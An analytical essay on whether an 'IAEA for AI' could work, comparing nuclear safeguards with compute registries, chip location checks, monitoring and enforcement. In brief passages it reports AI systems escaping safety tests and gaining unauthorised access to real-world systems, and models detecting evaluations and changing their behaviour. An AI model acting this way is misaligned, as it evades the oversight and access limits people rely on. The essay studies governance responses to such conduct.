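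Scholars have also argued over whether the comparison is useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early years of the technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy say that AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, comes mostly from private companies, and changes fast. They also say that experts disagree about its risks.

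Hatz replies that a comparison can teach something even where the two cases differ, for instance by showing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a reasonable argument for studying the IAEA, but not for copying it. Her review also covered only works that use the nuclear comparison, so it can't show whether aviation or medicine would be a better comparison.

### Which IAEA?

The IAEA of 1957 had broad formal rights over very few plants. By the 1970s it covered whole countries but mostly checked what governments declared, and the Additional Protocol of 1997 let inspectors look beyond those declarations. The scope and powers of an AI agency would depend on which of these versions it copied.

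| Version copied | What an AI agency would check | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single-plant rules of the 1960s | The data centres or batches of chips named in an agreement | A second data centre that the country built itself |
| Model agreement of 1971 | All the large data centres and chips that a country declares, at agreed points | An undeclared data centre, unless somebody told the agency where to look |
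| Additional Protocol of 1997 | Also planned data centres, chip factories, related research, and other places that raise a question | Anything in countries that decline to sign |

People who cite the IAEA as a model for AI usually have its latest form in mind, but they are describing how to found an agency, and no one offered governments that form in 1957. Belfield does address this. He notes that the first safeguards covered only small reactors and that the model agreement came more than a decade after the founding, and he expects an AI agency to grow in the same way.

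Belfield compares tests of AI models to IAEA safeguards "for assessing nuclear safety", but safeguards check whether a state has diverted nuclear material. A dangerously run reactor could still pass a safeguards inspection. The IAEA does advise on safety, but it reviews plants only when governments invite it to. An agency that decided whether an AI model was safe enough to release would therefore have a power that the IAEA does not have over reactors.

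A national regulator may be a better precedent for that job. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six governance arrangements on criteria from political theory. He rated the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI above the IAEA on the power to correct what goes wrong, because the FDA can order changes and recall products. Rost says these are one analyst's ratings, but the two agencies' legal powers do differ in this way.

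### How long it takes

Proposals tend to mention that rivals founded the IAEA during the Cold War, but leave out how long its inspection rules took to develop. The agency was operating less than four years after Eisenhower's 1953 speech, but the first general inspection rules came in 1961, rules covering whole countries in 1971, and broader access for inspectors in 1997.

The IAEA took 14 years to get from its Statute to rules for whole countries, and AI developers will not wait that long. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, from an Uppsala University research sprint in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. At that rate, 14 years would span 7 to 28 cycles. Altman wants an agency that responds rapidly, but the IAEA has seldom done so.

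Governments have sometimes acted quickly, though. After Iraq, the Board took only months to tighten the rule on reporting new plants, and governments agreed on two conventions within months of Chernobyl. Both changes added to an existing organisation and placed only light duties on governments. Guterres's one-year deadline seems less far-fetched if it applies only to his suggested starting point, which The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes as agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. A year would be very ambitious for setting up an inspectorate.

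### What governments would get for it

Most governments joined the IAEA to get reactors, isotopes and training, and tolerated inspections. Many AI proposals describe inspections at length but say little about what a country without an AI industry would receive.

The exceptions come mainly from outside the leading AI countries. At the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke, participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, to give every country access to a basic amount. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

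The nearest precedent for a shared pool of GPUs is the IAEA's bank of fissile material, which stayed empty because buyers found it simpler to deal directly with Washington or Moscow. A GPU pool could also stay empty if countries can rent computing power more easily from an American or Chinese company. Inspection spread instead because the United States decided in the 1960s to write IAEA safeguards into its own supply contracts.

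Belfield's proposal works like those contracts, with chips in place of uranium. Chips would give the supplier more leverage. A country can keep uranium for decades, but chip designers replace their best products every year or two, so a country that loses its supplier soon falls behind. He concedes that the scheme would reward smuggling and encourage countries to make their own chips. The scheme also raises the old problem that an agency that hands out a technology helps spread what it is supposed to monitor, though a pool of chips far too small to train a frontier model would mostly avoid this.

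### If the leaders were exempt

The NPT exempts five states from compulsory inspection. If an AI agency also exempted the leading AI powers, it would leave out the companies that train the most capable models and fail at most of its purpose.

The exemption for nuclear-weapon states did less damage than it might seem, because a government that openly makes bombs has little reason to divert material from its power stations. That argument doesn't work for AI, because many of the accidents people fear could begin in any leading laboratory, whatever its government intends. According to Stanciuc, the 21 leaders said that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

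Several writers recognize the unfairness. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like a way to lock in the American lead, and that rivals would see a similar AI plan the same way. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. On that view, an AI treaty has to wait until the United States and China both think a race endangers them.

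An agency could apply the same rules to every member, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) reports that after the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, Russia lost its seat on the governing body of the convention's inspectorate but faced no official investigation. Equal rules are still better than a written exemption, because other members can at least say that a country has broken them.

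The leading powers have so far promised little. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

### Chips as the new uranium

Safeguards work because a bomb needs a material that is hard to make and possible to measure. The usual candidate for an AI equivalent is computing power, or "compute". Developers build a model in a training run, a calculation that can occupy thousands of chips for months. Its size can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In the early 2020s, governments began to set extra rules for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022.

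Belfield compares training AI models to enriching uranium, because both turn a scarce input into something powerful inside a large, expensive plant that uses a lot of electricity. In 2024 he expected that by 2030 the largest training run could use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 2,000 times the threshold. It would be hard to hide, because it would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

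The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower than the one for nuclear technology. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage points to TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. He thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones.

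Chips are also easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units that can carry serial numbers, which avoids the measurement error that troubles large reprocessing plants. If a country has registered 100,000 chips and moved 10,000 of them elsewhere, an inspector who checks 44 at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 1,000, the inspector needs about 230 checks for a 90 per cent chance.

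An inventory of chips does not show what they compute. Instruments can distinguish uranium enriched to 90 per cent from reactor fuel, but the same cluster can train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, and the inventory will be correct both times. Belfield therefore wants usage reports as well. In one scheme he describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run.

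The threshold is another weak point. The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium is probably too high, but the amount a bomb needs does not fall every year, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve. If it halved each year, to use a made-up rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, far below the threshold. Yet Belfield expects governments to *raise* the threshold over time, so that it continues to catch only the few largest training runs. That makes sense if the main worry is the newest models, but it doesn't help with an older danger that no longer takes a large run to produce.

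AI models also differ from nuclear material in that they can be copied, which proposals that start from chips tend to overlook. An IAEA inspector who finds 8 kilograms of plutonium missing knows there is one bomb's worth to find. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called "weights", and a thief can copy it while leaving the original in place. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Checks on chips can therefore control who makes a dangerous model, but inspectors can learn very little from them about who has it once the weights have been stolen or published.

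Planners have misjudged scarcity before, when the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants based their 1946 plan partly on a guess that rich uranium deposits were few. Prospectors proved them wrong within about a decade. Belfield thinks concentration in chip making will last for the foreseeable future because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build up. He has better evidence than the consultants had, but he acknowledges that his scenarios lose much of their point if developers learn to train models across scattered sites or with far less computing power.

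### Finding what nobody declared

Iraq passed its IAEA inspections because inspectors checked only the sites it had declared, and it had not declared its enrichment plants. An AI agency would have the same difficulty detecting a data centre full of smuggled chips, or a training run split among many ordinary-looking sites.

One remedy is a chip that reveals its location. The auditor sends it a signed question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a correct answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A slow answer doesn't establish the chip's location, since anyone can add delay. Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late. The delay over 8,000 kilometres is actually at least 50 milliseconds, which makes the method more practical than he suggests. But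 it works only on chips that have the feature, and only if the holder lets them answer.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would add a monitoring network that draws on electricity grids, chip exports, cloud use and data that companies volunteer. They studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. Electricity use is the most promising of these signals because a 5-gigawatt site uses too much to hide.

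Brundage expects that an agency could keep track of the ten largest data centres, but would find the top 100 much harder and the top 1,000 harder still. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the swipe sample, which can reveal uranium enrichment long after workers have removed the equipment. A training run leaves no such particles to collect, although there may be logs and invoices, and employees may talk about it.

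### Somebody else's decision

Writing during the bombing of Iran, Brundage defines an IAEA for AI as an agency with access to the largest data centres and credibility as a neutral judge of the facts. He argues that the IAEA largely had both access and credibility, and hardly anyone doubted its main findings about Iran, but this did not prevent a war. He still favours an AI agency, which he thinks may be necessary but not sufficient.

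Brundage adds two problems that are only hinted at in the nuclear record. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment much better than its intentions, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. In AI, it might be similarly hard to tell whether a company has quietly switched off a safety feature that slowed its research. Also, the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, while a dangerous change to an AI system might take hours or minutes, and Brundage does not claim to know which.

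People who propose an agency for AI often say that it would "verify compliance" without explaining what would happen after it found a violation. At the IAEA, verification ends with a report to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. Wasil shows that enforcement of the chemical weapons ban has a similar problem. The chemical weapons inspectorate suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia supported Syria, and the Security Council did not agree on anything stronger.

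Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to demand a special "challenge" inspection of a violator that has a great power behind it. They would have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. The idea is attractive, but the alarm threshold would need to be set carefully. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate that the IAEA commonly accepts for a yearly nuclear material balance, weekly checks on 100 data centres would trigger about five needless inspections every week.

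The other answer is to rely on suppliers, who don't need the Security Council's approval to refuse a sale. Belfield goes further and discusses chips that slow down or stop unless an outside party keeps renewing a signed certificate. The IAEA has never had a comparable power to make a reactor shut down by withdrawing its approval. Buyers would want to know who controlled the certificates, and many would suspect the US government.

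### Inspectors who have to judge

Rost thinks the IAEA model breaks down at testing, because someone who tests what an AI system can do may need to be as capable as the system. A nuclear inspector with a scale and a radiation detector doesn't need to be able to design a bomb. Rost cites research in which recent models detected with up to 80 per cent accuracy that they were being tested, and others adjusted their behaviour when they detected a test. Tests also can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though they can show that it has one.

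The second half of that argument is less damaging than the first, because the IAEA can't prove that a country has no secret plant either. Its most favourable conclusion is only that it found no indication of one. But nuclear inspectors don't face the problem that an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, because measuring plutonium doesn't change the reading it gives.

An IAEA for AI would face a staffing problem like the one the consultants of 1946 anticipated when they doubted that good scientists would want to be inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate already loses expertise because it also limits staff to seven years.

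The best reply is that inspectors could check what the developer does and leave much of the judging to others. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An inspector could confirm that a company ran the required tests before release, kept its logs and guarded its weights, without having to be smarter than the model. IAEA inspectors use a plant's accounting records in much the same way. These checks would not show whether the required tests were any good, so experts would still have to write the tests and revise them often. Brundage hopes that AI auditors will help, but someone would then have to establish how far the auditors can be trusted.

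### Taking the tools without the agency

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), Krawec looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and judges how feasible each equivalent is technically, institutionally, politically and in the short term. She does not argue for or against an IAEA for AI.

Krawec discusses three measures in detail. The IAEA keeps a database of public information. Software updates it twice a day with news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts, and analysts then correct it by hand. Krawec rates a similar database for AI highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reports by companies, which already publish "system cards" describing what their models can do and how they tested them. She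 gives a low rating to lists of all the hardware in a data centre, the counterpart of a nuclear plant's inventory, because no organisation has the power to demand them.

So the tool most like traditional safeguards is the least available, and the easiest one depends on what companies choose to publish or fail to keep secret. Starting with public information would still usefully reverse the IAEA's order, since the agency made little systematic use of such information before 1991. More broadly, Krawec advises combining public sources, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements, because a false statement in one is likely to conflict with the others.

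Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate instead. They model it on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, especially in its dealings with industry, and would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup. To support the choice of an international inspectorate, they report that 47.4 per cent of the multilateral mechanisms in their data use one, against 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones. The difference is large, but more than half of the multilateral mechanisms do not use one.

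### One design put to the test

Belfield's plan deserves the closest check because he answers most of the questions that others skip.

| Question | Belfield's answer | Against the IAEA's record |
|---|---|---|
| Which IAEA? | Five phases, from shared testing to trial inspections of data centres | The IAEA had inspection rights from the start and made its first visit in 1962; his agency would get them last |
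| How long? | Years or decades | Realistic for an institution, slow for AI |
| What do members get? | Advanced chips, and help with skills and computing power | Like the American supply contracts, which spread inspection |
| Who is exempt? | Nobody on paper, but China would probably stay outside | The Soviet Union helped to write the IAEA Statute |
| What replaces fissile material? | Advanced chips and very large training runs | Easier to count, harder to interpret |
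| How would it find undeclared work? | A chip registry, random audits and location checks | Strong on registered chips, weak on any others |
| Who enforces? | Governments that export chips | Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with no veto to overcome |
| Who judges capability? | National AI safety institutes | Safeguards offer no precedent |

The answers on rewards and enforcement are the strongest part. Both depend on suppliers that buyers can't easily replace, and the United States had influence over safeguards in the 1960s because it was such a supplier.

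Belfield's agency was to grow out of national rules and a network of government AI safety institutes, and both have weakened since he wrote. Rost reports that in January 2025 an American executive order revoked the earlier federal requirements, that the United States later withdrew from joint testing, and that the British institute gets access to new models only when companies allow it. Belfield's phases assume that the national regimes come first, so the whole sequence now has to wait for national rules in the United States, the country with the most to inspect.

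China is the harder problem. Belfield thinks it would probably stay out because of its rivalry with the United States, its anger at American chip controls, and Western fears of spying. Without China, an agency of American allies would inspect the countries that worry its sponsors least. Others could also easily describe it as an instrument of American policy, roughly as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Belfield replies that existing export controls already shut China out of advanced chips, whereas his agreement would give it a way back in if it accepted verification. That would improve China's present position, but China would have to seek certification from its main rival's allies.

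### In defence of a weak start

Belfield's broader defence is that the first steps don't have to be strong. He argues that once governments have common standards, they will want to close loopholes and stop others from undercutting them, and an agency will gain powers as the IAEA did. No government is about to offer an AI inspectorate the rights in the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, so the realistic alternative to a weak agency may be no agency at all.

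In the IAEA's history, some clauses that looked unimportant at first turned out to be useful, although other weak beginnings, such as the fuel bank, stayed weak. The founders of an AI agency could improve the agency's chances of success by including a right to ask about undeclared sites, even if they expected it to be used rarely.

A weak agency can also do harm by reassuring people. For years the IAEA truthfully reported that Iraq's declared material was in place while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. A certificate that covered only the data centres a country chose to declare could mislead in the same way, and governments might use it as a reason to do nothing more.

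The defence depends most on how much warning there would be. Iraq had been working on enrichment for about ten years when inspectors discovered it, but it still had no bomb, so governments had time to change the rules. If the dangerous steps in AI take months, as Brundage thinks they may, an agency that starts weak could also learn from its first failure, but if they take minutes, inspectors would arrive too late however strong their inspection rights were.
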